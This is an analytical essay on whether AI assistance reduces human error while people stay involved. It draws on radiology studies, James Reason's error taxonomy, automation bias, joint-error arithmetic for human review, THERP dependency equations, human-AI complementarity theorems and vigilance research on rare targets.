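# Does AI reduce human error, and why does error persist while people stay involved?

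## Human error, automation and the claim under test

Human error is an action or omission that departs from what a person intended or from what the task required. Examples include a nurse setting a pump to the wrong rate, a pilot misreading an altitude, and a clerk typing a figure into the wrong cell. Engineers built autopilots, alarms and automatic shutdowns partly to prevent such errors or limit the damage, and hospitals, carmakers, courts and employers now adopt artificial intelligence (AI) partly for the same reason. Most of these systems still involve a person who must approve the machine's output, may override it, or must monitor it. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop.

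AHRQ PSNet's *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors in safety-critical industries* (2025), a short notice of a research review on a US government patient-safety site, describes a typical arrangement in health care. AI helps to detect diagnostic errors, and the clinician decides whether to follow its suggestion. The clinician whose errors the software should catch therefore also judges whether it has caught one. Whether this arrangement reduces error depends on the baseline and on what counts as an error.

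### One scan, read with AI

When a radiologist reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, alongside an AI program's suggestion, errors can arise well before the reading. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review that follows imaging through nine stages, reports that an incomplete referral may degrade the performance of the software that later selects the imaging protocol. The program must also receive the right images of the right patient. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), written on behalf of five radiology societies, warns that the labels on image files are often a poor guide to their contents, because study and series names vary and some fields may be incomplete. Even an accurate program can read the wrong images if somebody has entered the wrong patient.

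Somebody also has to set the system up, which includes choosing a threshold, the score above which the program flags a scan as suspicious. Brady and colleagues cite a commercial breast-screening product whose software update changed the recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests) so much that users had to recalibrate the threshold. A clinic that installed the update but kept the old threshold would have recalled a different number of women, even if its radiologists read scans the same way as before.

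Then the radiologist reads the output, and how it is displayed matters. In a study of lung nodules that Brady and colleagues describe, many radiologists preferred the program's marks laid over the image, but plain text output improved their performance and the overlay did not. The radiologist then decides whether to agree with the suggestion and acts on that decision by dictating a report, recalling the patient or ordering a biopsy. Even after deciding correctly, the radiologist can dictate "left" for "right".

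*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* puts rough numbers on a chain like this one using failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team scores each possible failure for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how easily it escapes notice, then multiplies the three scores. The highest product in its table, 240, belongs to a faulty prediction from a model that is not robust (3 for occurrence, 8 for severity, 10 for escaping notice). Improper input to the AI gets 30. A person who misinterprets the data unprompted gets 120 (3 × 10 × 4), as does a person who misinterprets the data because the AI output was faulty (6 × 10 × 2). This last entry is a human error that begins with a machine error, which a simple opposition of the two would leave out. The scores are the authors' judgements for a simplified example, not measured frequencies.

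Manufacturers seldom mention user error as a risk of AI medical devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared by the US regulator and finds user error among the reported risks for 30 of them, or 4.3%. That low share may partly reflect sparse risk reporting in general, since manufacturers reported potential health risks of any kind for only 42 devices.

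### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The standard classification of human error comes from the psychologist James Reason. *To Err is Human* (Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson, 2000) reports that he defines error as the failure of a planned series of thoughts or actions to achieve its intended result, when that failure is not due to chance. Either the action does not go as the person intended, or it does and the plan was wrong.

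A *slip* is an action that differs from what the person intended, such as a doctor writing 10 mg when they mean to prescribe 1 mg. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a chemist who transposed some figures while calculating quantities. The reaction ran with only 70% of the base it needed, and the explosion destroyed the plant. There was no system for checking the calculation.

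A *lapse* is a failure of memory. The same guidance describes an experienced tanker driver who had almost finished filling his vehicle when a nearby telephone rang. He closed the valves, answered the call, came back and drove away with the hose still attached.

A *mistake* is a wrong plan that the person carries out as intended. HSE gives the example of an operator who had often filled a certain tank and expected it to take about 30 minutes. The pipe into the tank was now wider, so the tank filled faster. When the high-level alarms went off, he ignored them because he thought the tank could not be full yet, and it overflowed. The case is relevant here because the alarms were correct and the operator overruled them based on his experience.

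*Violations*, unlike all of these, are deliberate. The person knows the rule and breaks it, usually to get the job done and seldom out of malice. For example, a department may require radiologists to record their own reading before they open the AI's suggestion. A radiologist with a long queue who opens the suggestion first commits a violation, even if every reading turns out correct.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. HSE advises in its online guidance that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, which happen even to highly trained people doing familiar work, but that better design can make them rarer. Training in good procedures does help against mistakes. Skill may even make some slips harder to catch, because more skilled users pay less attention to results that ought to be routine, according to *Reducing number entry errors*. Software should do well against slips,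 since a tenfold overdose looks odd whatever the doctor intended. It should do less well against a mistake based on wrong information if it works from the same information.

### Errors that come with the machine

Two further terms describe how people behave when a machine does part of their task. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other available information contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review on AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. A radiologist with this bias has the contrary evidence on the screen but discounts it. *Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of a machine that has been reliable, so that people notice its failures late or not at all. A complacent radiologist has stopped looking for contrary evidence. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, and one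 person may show both in the same afternoon.

The resulting errors take two forms. A *commission error* is acting on the machine's wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, for example, inexperienced readers became more suspicious of harmless blood vessels that the AI had wrongly marked. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Safety engineers also use these terms more broadly, for any wrong step (commission) or forgotten step (omission). The failure table above gives a low score to the chance that a misreading caused by faulty AI output goes unnoticed. Results like the aneurysm readings cast some doubt on that score.

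People also err by relying on the machine too little. Brady and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists and other physicians rated the same information about a chest X-ray as less reliable when it seemed to come from an AI rather than a human expert. But they also expect people to catch some wrong outputs that the software cannot detect, because people understand the clinical context. A person in the loop can therefore both remove and add errors, and a study that counts only one of these will be misleading.

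The likely errors depend on what the machine does. If it only *warns*, the person does the task and the machine alerts them when something crosses a limit, as the alarm on the tank does. People can ignore a true alarm, assume that silence means all is well, or be overwhelmed by too many alarms. HSE lists the distraction of 100 alarms among the reasons operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant failed to diagnose a stuck valve in 1979. If the machine *advises*, it offers an answer and the person decides, as with the mammogram. Commission errors typically occur in this second arrangement.

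A machine can also *act under supervision*. An infusion pump delivers the drug or an autopilot flies the aircraft, and a person is there to step in. The danger in this role is that the supervisor notices a problem too late, and HSE tells companies not to assume that an operator will always be present, detect a problem and act immediately. Brady and colleagues add the danger of deskilling, in which people who have long used a machine for a task become less able to do it unaided. This danger is greatest where the person must take over when the machine fails. The same software can move from one role to the other. A program that marks suspicious mammograms for a radiologist is advising, but it begins to act if a clinic lets it clear low-scoring mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Good results in the advisory role would not show that this second use is safe.

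### Three claims and three baselines

"AI reduces human error" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own comparison.

The most modest version of the claim is that a person with AI makes fewer errors than the person alone. Researchers call this *augmentation*. Testing it requires the same people, or comparable ones, to judge comparable cases with and without AI.

A stricter meaning is that a person with AI makes fewer errors than the AI alone. When the combination outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, this is called *synergy*, or complementarity. Testing for it requires the AI's score on the same cases, at the same threshold and in the same software version. The breast-screening update shows that this score can change between versions.

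The strongest version of the claim is that error can disappear while a person stays involved. Its baseline is zero errors, so neither the person's earlier error rate nor the machine's helps to establish it. Testing it requires finding every wrong outcome, including those that surface late, such as a cancer that nobody saw on the scan.

A hypothetical example shows how these claims differ. Suppose that out of 100 scans, a radiologist alone misjudges 12, the AI alone misjudges 6, and the radiologist with the AI misjudges 8. This is augmentation, because the radiologist makes fewer errors with the AI than without it, though errors remain. It is not synergy, because the AI alone does better, and the radiologist's involvement adds two errors on balance. A company could truthfully advertise that its product cuts radiologists' errors by a third, even though the hospital would have fewer errors using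 the AI alone. If the radiologist and AI together misjudged only 5 scans, there would be synergy, but they would still make 5 errors.

Studies often compare a person using AI only with a person working alone. This is understandable, because the product is usually meant for doctors and the practical question is whether they should have it. But the comparison does not show whether the person adds anything to the machine. People usually expect a benefit because they assume the person and the machine will catch each other's errors, but Brady and colleagues note that recent studies question this premise. How much a second check can add depends partly on how often both checkers fail on the same case.

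A single error count can also hide a trade-off between types of error. If a radiologist using AI misses fewer cancers but recalls more healthy women, whether error has fallen depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary recall.

Reason (1995), who founded the classification, held in *Understanding adverse events* that human fallibility can be moderated but not eliminated. Five years later, in *Human error*, Reason (2000) divided error management into limiting dangerous errors and, because this will never wholly work, building systems that tolerate errors and contain the damage. This is an expert's general judgement, made long before current AI, and it does not settle how far errors can be reduced in a particular task.

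### The objection to "human error" as a cause

Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who research safety in complex systems, object to the term "human error". They see it as a label that people attach to an action once they know how it turned out. Because the label looks like an explanation, the inquiry stops, often at the person closest to the accident, and the bad design that made the action likely remains in place.

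Kohn and colleagues give an example. A nurse new to the operating room prepared three infusion pumps for heart surgery, one of them a slightly different model from those she knew. The anaesthetist usually checked the pumps, but he arrived late from another operation and only glanced at them. During surgery one pump let the drug flow freely, and the patient received an overdose but recovered. The anaesthetist was convinced that somebody had inserted the tubing wrongly, while the nurse felt that he had failed to check. The staff had thrown the tubing away, the engineers found the pump in working order, and the review could not establish what had happened. Neither the nurse nor the anaesthetist knew whether a pump could have a built-in mechanism to prevent free flow.

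One could attribute that case to "human error" by either person. Kohn and colleagues instead point to the three devices with many steps each, the lack of a standard checklist, possible scheduling problems and limited training for new staff. Retraining the nurse would have changed almost none of this. They also warn of hindsight bias, which makes what nobody saw at the time seem obvious to a reviewer who knows the outcome. Reason similarly treats errors as consequences more than causes, and cites a finding from aircraft maintenance that about 90% of quality lapses were judged blameless.

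The objection largely applies to AI too. When a radiologist follows a wrong suggestion, the mistake is easily recorded as human error. Yet Brady and colleagues report that sending AI results only to the hospital's image archive, as most installations do, has been shown to increase automation bias among radiologists. If a different display would have prevented the mistake, calling it the radiologist's error does little to explain why it happened.

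Automation would not necessarily prevent most accidents, although it is often promoted on the grounds that people cause most of them. HSE estimates that up to 80% of accidents may be due, at least in part, to people's actions or omissions, but adds that this is unsurprising because people are involved in everything from design to demolition. A machine that replaces the operator still needs people to design, install and maintain it. Accident figures also leave out the accidents that people prevented. Reason counts human adjustment to changing events among a system's most important safeguards, and observes that successful outcomes rarely attract attention.

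We can still compare outcomes, because counting missed cancers, overdoses or crashes under each arrangement doesn't require a theory of blame. All three claims still make sense if "error" means a wrong result, whoever or whatever contributed to it. Classifying errors as slips or mistakes also still helps in choosing a remedy. I don't think the objection makes the front-line person irrelevant, and HSE itself sees obvious merit in managing how such people perform, provided that one also considers the context. The objection most weakens the claim about elimination. If a badly chosen threshold counts as somebody's error just as a misread scan does, removing the radiologist would not eliminate human error from the result.

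## Why automation should lower error, and what a human check adds or costs

### What machines do better

Simple automation can prevent some of the errors described above. If a tanker's brakes stay locked until the driver stows the hose, he cannot drag it away, even when a ringing telephone distracts him. A program that recalculated the quantities for each batch would probably have caught the chemist's transposed figures. Pharmacy software can compare every prescription with the patient's weight, allergies and other drugs, and it runs the same comparison at any hour. A pharmacist with a long queue intends to check every prescription this way but does so only for some.

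Blocking an action is a stronger safeguard than warning about it. In HSE's tank example, a valve that closed by itself at the high level would have prevented the overflow whatever the operator believed. But a block works only where wrong actions can be identified in advance. Driving off with the hose attached is always wrong, whereas a very large dose is usually wrong but occasionally what the patient needs. Blocking every such dose would harm a few patients, so someone at the hospital has to be able to lift the block.

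A conventional program also gives the same answer whenever it receives the same case, whereas an expert, such as a radiologist who reads one scan twice some months apart, may well reach two different conclusions. Language models are a partial exception among programs, because developers often set them to generate words partly at random. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, use this variation by asking a model the same question five times and taking the agreement among its answers as one measure of confidence.

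### Why consistency alone removes error

Psychologists studied the value of consistency long before current AI. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared clinicians' judgments with simple formulas that used recorded facts, and the formulas did as well or better in nearly all of the roughly twenty studies he found. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. The experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

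The psychologist Robyn Dawes drew attention to the finding that a simple model of an expert's judgement tends to predict outcomes somewhat better than the expert does. The model is a weighted sum of the facts of a case, with the weights chosen to reproduce the expert's past judgements as closely as possible. It contains no knowledge that the expert lacked and uses no data on how the cases turned out, so better weighting of the facts cannot explain its advantage. Dawes found this with a university admissions committee, whose own policy, applied mechanically, predicted students' later success better than the committee did.

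The explanation takes one line of algebra. Write the expert's rating of a case as J = M + e, where M is what the expert's usual policy implies for that case and e is whatever else moved the rating that day, such as fatigue or the case just before. Suppose that e averages zero and has nothing to do with the true outcome. Then

mean squared error of J = mean squared error of M + variance of e

The model of the judge keeps M and drops e, so the second term disappears. The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. If a policy is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an expert departs from it at random in one case out of ten, the expert is right in 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 cases. Applying the policy every time removes 6 of the expert's 26 errors without any new information about the cases.

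It leaves the other 20, which now recur whenever the same kind of case comes up. The argument also assumes that the departures are noise. Meehl's own counterexample was a man whom a formula rightly expects to go to the cinema every Friday, until the Friday he has a broken leg. An observer who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) turns Meehl's position into two assumptions that can both be true: the algorithm beats the person both at detecting a disease and at ruling it out, yet in some cases the person is right and the algorithm wrong. The case for a human check depends on those exceptions, and on whether people can recognise them without seeing exceptions where there are none.

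### The joint error

Let *a* be the share of cases that the machine alone gets wrong, and let a person review every output. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of the machine's wrong outputs that end in a right decision because of the person. The harmful override rate, *s*, is the share of its right outputs that end in a wrong decision because of the person. Errors then reach the final decision by two routes. The reviewer fails to correct a fraction 1 − c of the machine's errors, which contributes a(1 − c), and spoils a fraction s of its right answers, which contributes (1 − a)s. The joint error is

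E = a(1 − c) + (1 − a)s

Without the reviewer, the error rate would be a, so review helps only if ac > (1 − a)s, meaning that corrections outnumber harmful overrides. The table shows the results over 10,000 cases for a reviewer who corrects 40% of the machine's errors and spoils 2% of its right answers.

| Machine's error rate | Machine's errors | Corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors after review |
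|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 780 (7.8%) |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 (4.9%) |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 258 (2.6%) |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 200 | 206 (2.1%) |

The reviewer is equally careful in every row, but a more accurate machine leaves more right answers to spoil for each wrong one to fix. Review breaks even when the machine's error rate, a, equals s/(s + c), here about 4.8%. Below that rate, review adds more errors than it removes. For review to reduce errors, the correction rate, c, must be more than 99 times the harmful override rate, s, if the machine errs once in 100 cases, and more than 999 times if it errs once in 1,000.

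As a approaches zero, E approaches s. If a person can overturn any output, and overturns right ones at a steady rate, then no improvement in the machine brings the joint error below that rate. Such an override can be a slip rather than a misjudgement. A reviewer who agrees with the machine but clicks the wrong button once in 1,000 cases has an s of 0.1%.

The formula counts every error equally, although a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall are not equally harmful. In the 1% row, the reviewer introduces about five errors for each one corrected. If the corrected errors were missed cancers and the new ones were unnecessary recalls, review would still be worthwhile as long as a missed cancer is more than about five times as bad as an unnecessary recall.

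A comparison with the person alone would not reveal the extra errors, because a reviewer who misjudges 12% of cases unaided still does far better with a machine that misjudges 1%. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that in many studies people do better with AI because the AI was more accurate than they were to begin with. Participants could have got the benefit by always following its advice, which, apart from ethical and legal reasons, leaves open why a person should decide at all.

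Campagner and colleagues prove a general version of the condition. They sort every case by whether the person's first judgement, the AI's output and the final decision were right or wrong, and they assume nothing about how people reason. When the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person keeps their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, synergy occurs if and only if the person's successful overrides outnumber the harmful ones. Their counts from seven clinical studies show that the share of AI errors people correct is not enough to tell whether they improve on the AI. Radiologists reading knee scans with a simulated AI corrected 66% of its errors but changed 20% of its right answers to wrong ones, and their final error rate (22.7%) was higher than the AI's (19.8%). Endoscopists assessing colorectal lesions corrected only 42% of the AI's errors but changed 5.5% of its right answers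 to wrong ones, and their final error rate was 19.8%, compared with 27.1% for the AI alone.

### If the rates change

The table holds c and s fixed while the machine improves, and there are good reasons to doubt that they would stay fixed.

The correction rate will probably fall. Developers tend to remove the obvious errors first, and the ones that remain may be harder for people to see too. People may also check less. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong algorithm discourages the corrections that would make the person useful. In their data, the AI outperformed unaided clinicians in four of the seven studies, and review failed to improve on the AI in the same four. This doesn't establish that the better AI made clinicians less vigilant, because the pattern would be the same if they were simply weaker at the task.

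The harmful override rate may fall as well, because people who trust a machine leave its right answers alone. This would weaken the table's conclusion but not reverse it. If the reviewer of the 1% machine overrides half as often in both directions, so that c is 20% and s is 1%, the joint error drops from 2.6% to 1.8%, which is still worse than 1%. Whether review helps depends on the ratio of c to s. General deference lowers both rates together and brings the joint error closer to a, but the person has to override more selectively to get it below a.

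Shi and colleagues observed something like this when 416 people answered questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three who worked unaided answered correctly on 36.7% of the questions that a model, Anthropic's Sonnet, got wrong. Groups who saw three candidate answers from the model, with short reasons, answered only 20.6% of such questions correctly, but their accuracy on the questions it got right was 7.3 percentage points higher. Overall accuracy was similar, at 62.5% without the model's answers and 61.7% with them, so the loss of corrections would not be visible in an overall score. The comparison was observational, so it does not establish that the assistance caused the change.

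A person who cannot override the machine adds no s. An auditor who examines a sample of decisions after they take effect can neither spoil nor rescue any of them, so the error stays at a until somebody uses the findings to improve the machine. For a supervisor who can stop a process but cannot start one, s consists only of needless stops, which may do little harm on a production line but be dangerous on a motorway.

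Another remedy is to review fewer cases. If the machine with 100 errors in 10,000 cases can flag 1,000 cases containing 80 of those errors, the same reviewer, looking only at the flagged cases, corrects 32 errors and spoils about 18 right answers. That leaves about 86 errors, compared with 100 for the machine alone and 258 when the reviewer checks everything. Review helps here because the error rate among the flagged cases is 8%, above the break-even point. This approach requires the machine's errors to occur where its confidence is low, because a wrong answer given with high confidence would never reach the reviewer.

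Removing the person does not remove error either, because the joint error is then a, which includes wrong outputs caused by a misfiled scan or an outdated threshold. The formula therefore shows only that a reviewer with a given c and s raises the error when the machine is accurate enough, not that people prevent error from reaching zero.

### Why two checks do not multiply

Organisations often add a second check because they believe failure rates multiply, but this is true only if the second person is no more likely to fail when the first has failed. If a nurse sets a pump wrongly once in 100 times, and an anaesthetist independently overlooks a wrong setting once in 100 times, a wrong setting should reach the patient once in 10,000 times. In the heart operation that Kohn and colleagues describe, the pump was a slightly different model and the schedule was tight, and both could plausibly have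 made errors more likely in the set-up and the check.

Nuclear engineers have had a standard way to allow for this since 1980, when *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) set out THERP, a method for estimating operators' error rates. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reproduces the dependency equations from the handbook's 1983 edition. Each gives the chance that the second action fails once the first has failed, where k is the chance that the second would fail if the two were independent. The last two columns apply the equations to two actions that each fail 1% of the time.

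| Dependence | Chance of second failure after a first | With k = 1% | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 6% | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 15% | about 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 50.5% | about 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

High dependence makes the pair about 50 times more likely to fail than multiplying their separate failure rates would predict. Even low dependence makes failure six times more likely. All five equations have the form d + (1 − d)k, where d is the degree of dependence: 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. When k is small, d matters far more than k. Under high dependence, halving k, the anaesthetist's own failure rate, from 1% to 0.5% barely changes the result.

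The three intermediate values of d deserve less trust than their long use suggests. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them as data came in, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park tried to estimate d from student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions they got values from 20% to 100%, all well above the "low" level. They acknowledge that this result is preliminary. Each estimate rests on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and they took k from another method because they could not measure it. In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a newer model that traces how a first failure changes the circumstances of the actions that follow.

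Swain and Guttmann wrote about successive human actions, but the same reasoning applies when a person checks a machine. If the two failed independently, a reviewer who errs in 1% of cases when working alone would catch 99% of the machine's errors. A reviewer who catches only 40% of them has a degree of dependence of about 60%, a little above the handbook's "high". Some of this dependence may come from the cases, because a blurred scan is hard for both the machine and the reviewer to read, and some from shared information, such as the same incomplete referral. The order of work, which a hospital can change more easily than the scans, can add more, because a reviewer who sees the machine's answer first no longer forms a separate opinion.

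The dependence equations also cover only a second check that either catches an error or misses it. If the checker can also overturn a correct setting, that adds s to the error rate, so "1 in 200" is too low.

### Limits on combining two judgements

The final answer can come from a statistical rule instead of a person. The rule combines the person's answer with the machine's, each given separately. This removes automation bias, and the remaining question is how accurate two imperfect judgements can be when combined.

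Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out an answer under specific assumptions and tested it on images. In their model each judge, human or machine, gives every possible label a score, and the score of the true label is higher on average than the others. The scores are noisy, and the noise of two judges may be correlated. The combining rule has learned from cases with known answers how accurate each judge is and how strongly they correlate. If two judges are equally good, with a signal of strength r (the advantage of the true label relative to the noise), the pair has strength

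r × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

where ρ is the correlation. With no correlation the second judge raises the strength by 41%, and with perfect correlation by nothing.

They then had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort 4,800 distorted pictures into 16 categories. The correlation was around 0.4 between a person and a machine, around 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. In the formula, a correlation of 0.4 gives a gain in strength of about 20%, compared with 8% for 0.7. The best theoretical argument for keeping a person involved is that a person is less likely than a second machine to repeat the first machine's errors. In 2026, Shi and colleagues found a similar gap with much newer systems and a different measure of correlation, which was 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between two models.

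The advantage holds only when the person and the machine are close in ability. Steyvers and colleagues compared mixed pairs with pairs of people and pairs of machines, which is a tougher test than beating either one alone. The mixed pair won only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy differences. By their formula, with correlations of 0.4 and 0.7, a person adds less than a second machine once the machine's signal is more than about a quarter stronger than the person's. AlexNet, the weakest of the five networks, sometimes helped a person less than another person did. Asking people how confident they were improved the result, especially on the most distorted images.

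In this model a weak partner never makes the pair worse than its better member, because the rule gives the weak partner's judgment suitably little weight. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives the corresponding result for a person who decides with AI advice. If she combines the advice perfectly with her own information, allowing for any overlap between them, access to AI cannot increase her error. She gains less when the overlap is greater or when she is more expert. On this account any loss comes from how people use the advice, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that they combine it perfectly with what they know.

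Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, drop the assumption that anyone knows how the two judges overlap. They consider yes-or-no questions and calibrated judges, meaning that of the cases to which a judge gives a 90% chance, 90% turn out positive. A fixed rule turns the judges' probabilities into a decision. They call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the *least* accurate judge in any set of cases. They prove that a rule can meet even this low standard only if it always follows the same judge, except where another judge is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities, majority voting and deferring to whoever is more confident are therefore all unreliable.

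A hypothetical set of 90 scans shows how this can happen. A radiologist and a program each estimate the chance of disease.

| Scans | Radiologist | Program | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 10% | 10% | all healthy |
| 8 | 10% | 80% | all diseased |
| 8 | 80% | 10% | all diseased |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | both healthy |

Both judges are calibrated. Of the 80 scans that the radiologist puts at 10%, 8 show disease, and of the 10 that she puts at 80%, 8 do. The same is true of the program's estimates. Working alone, each judge makes 10 errors. If the more confident judge decides each disputed scan, the result is always "healthy", because 10% is further from even odds than 80%. This rule misses all 16 diseased patients and makes 18 errors. Averaging the two estimates gives 45% for each disputed scan, which also classifies it as healthy and leads to the same 18 errors. The probabilities alone don't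 show that the higher estimate was right in every disagreement, but a clinic that had kept records of past disagreements would know this. It would make only 2 errors by recalling the patient whenever either estimate was 80%.

The theorem shows that any rule of this kind that sometimes departs from a single judge will do worse than every judge on some set of cases. It does not show that combining judgements usually fails. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, which examines whether people can improve a team with a language model that outperforms them, names calibration as the first requirement for a team to beat both its members. The example above shows that calibration is not enough, since both judges are calibrated and the combination still goes wrong.

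Peng and colleagues identify independence as one of two features of the methods that succeed, as when jurors who are each more often right than wrong reach their views separately and then vote. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) studies a similar rule, in which a person and a machine judge separately and a second person settles any disagreement. For yes-or-no questions, this gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and the machine. In simulations, it beat a vote among three people when the machine was more accurate than they were, and could do so even with a less accurate machine if the people's errors were strongly correlated with one another.

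The other feature is a record of how both judges did on the same cases, from which a system can learn when to trust each. Such records are hard to turn into gains. In Shi and colleagues' data, always picking the right answer when either the unaided groups or Sonnet had it would have scored 78.0%, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Yet across 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and pairing, even the best routing rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, on forecasting questions, current models' errors did not naturally differ enough from people's to guarantee a gain, and prompts designed to make them differ had limited effect.

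The exception in the theorem suggests a more modest role for the reviewer, who would change the machine's answer only when certain it is wrong. This gives up most of c to keep s very small. If the reviewer of the 1% machine caught only 10% of its errors but spoiled just one right answer in 2,000, the error rate would fall from 1% to about 0.95%. This small gain depends on the reviewer's certainty being justified, and would disappear if the reviewer spoiled one right answer in 900.

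## Experiments on people monitoring automation

Whether review lowers error depends heavily on how often the reviewer notices that the machine has failed. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, usually by asking people to watch an instrument or an automated task and respond when something goes wrong. Many of the later experiments bear on an argument by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied the operators of industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she wrote that automating a plant can add to the problems with its operators instead of solving them.

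### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who consider operators unreliable may try to remove them from the system. But designers make errors too, and Bainbridge thought their errors could be a major source of trouble in running a plant. She gave no figures because people who had collected them were reluctant to publish numbers that are hard to interpret.

Designers also leave operators the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. A plant may run itself in normal conditions but need a person for start-up and faults. Operators can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, which the designers may have done little to support. They typically have to check that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, take over or call someone who can.

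Bainbridge argued that monitoring automation is nearly impossible for people because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. A classic way to keep operators attentive is to make them log the readings, but she remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

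Even an alert operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the company installed it to decide faster than a person and take more variables into account. He can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and his judgement is a poor standard if the company automated the task because human judgement was inadequate for it.

Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, whereas novices overshoot and have to correct. After a long period of only monitoring, experienced operators may handle the process like novices. When a reading then swings, they can't easily tell whether the fault or their own correction caused it.

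An operator monitoring automation also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge observed that operators who control a process by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before they take over, to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator who must respond quickly to an alarm has no time for this. The automation may even have hidden the fault by compensating for it until it no longer could.

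People usually have to take over from automation when something is wrong, which calls for more skill than usual, and the more reliable the automation has been, the less practice they have had. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. She predicted that operators' skills would fade, and researchers have since measured a similar loss in doctors who use AI.

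Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and, for operators, some hands-on control in each shift and practice on simulators, though simulators cannot prepare them for faults that nobody has anticipated. She also noted that written procedures never cover every case, so a plant that trains its operators to follow instructions still relies on them to fill the gaps. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point, arguing that safety specialists treat variation in how people work as a liability even though few of their remedies would work without it.

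Her paper bases its argument on other people's studies, and some of their findings conflict with it. In one study, people controlled a single variable better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from Norman Mackworth, a psychologist who studied why wartime radar operators missed signals late in their watches. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, one per second, and press a key when it occasionally jumped two steps. In a two-hour session, they missed roughly 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and a little over 25% in each later half hour. Most of the decline came early, as Bainbridge wrote, but her word "impossible" is too strong, since the watchers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end.

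*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, whereas a double jump lasts only a moment. It adds that only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, while in most laboratory search tasks at least half the images contain the target.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested whether people miss targets more often just because the targets are rare. Observers searched cluttered pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects for a tool. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to a later paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Observers had unlimited time in both conditions, and the rare targets were no harder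 to see.

Some of these misses may be slips. People who say "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row begin to answer too fast, and they caught mistakes of this kind when experimenters let them correct their last answer. But speed does not seem to explain all the misses. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and notes that researchers have also found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

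Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe had expert radiologists read the same mammograms in a clinical setting where cancer was rare and in a session where it was common. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade-press account, reports that they missed 30% of the cancers in the clinical setting and 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common.

People miss rarer targets even more often. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

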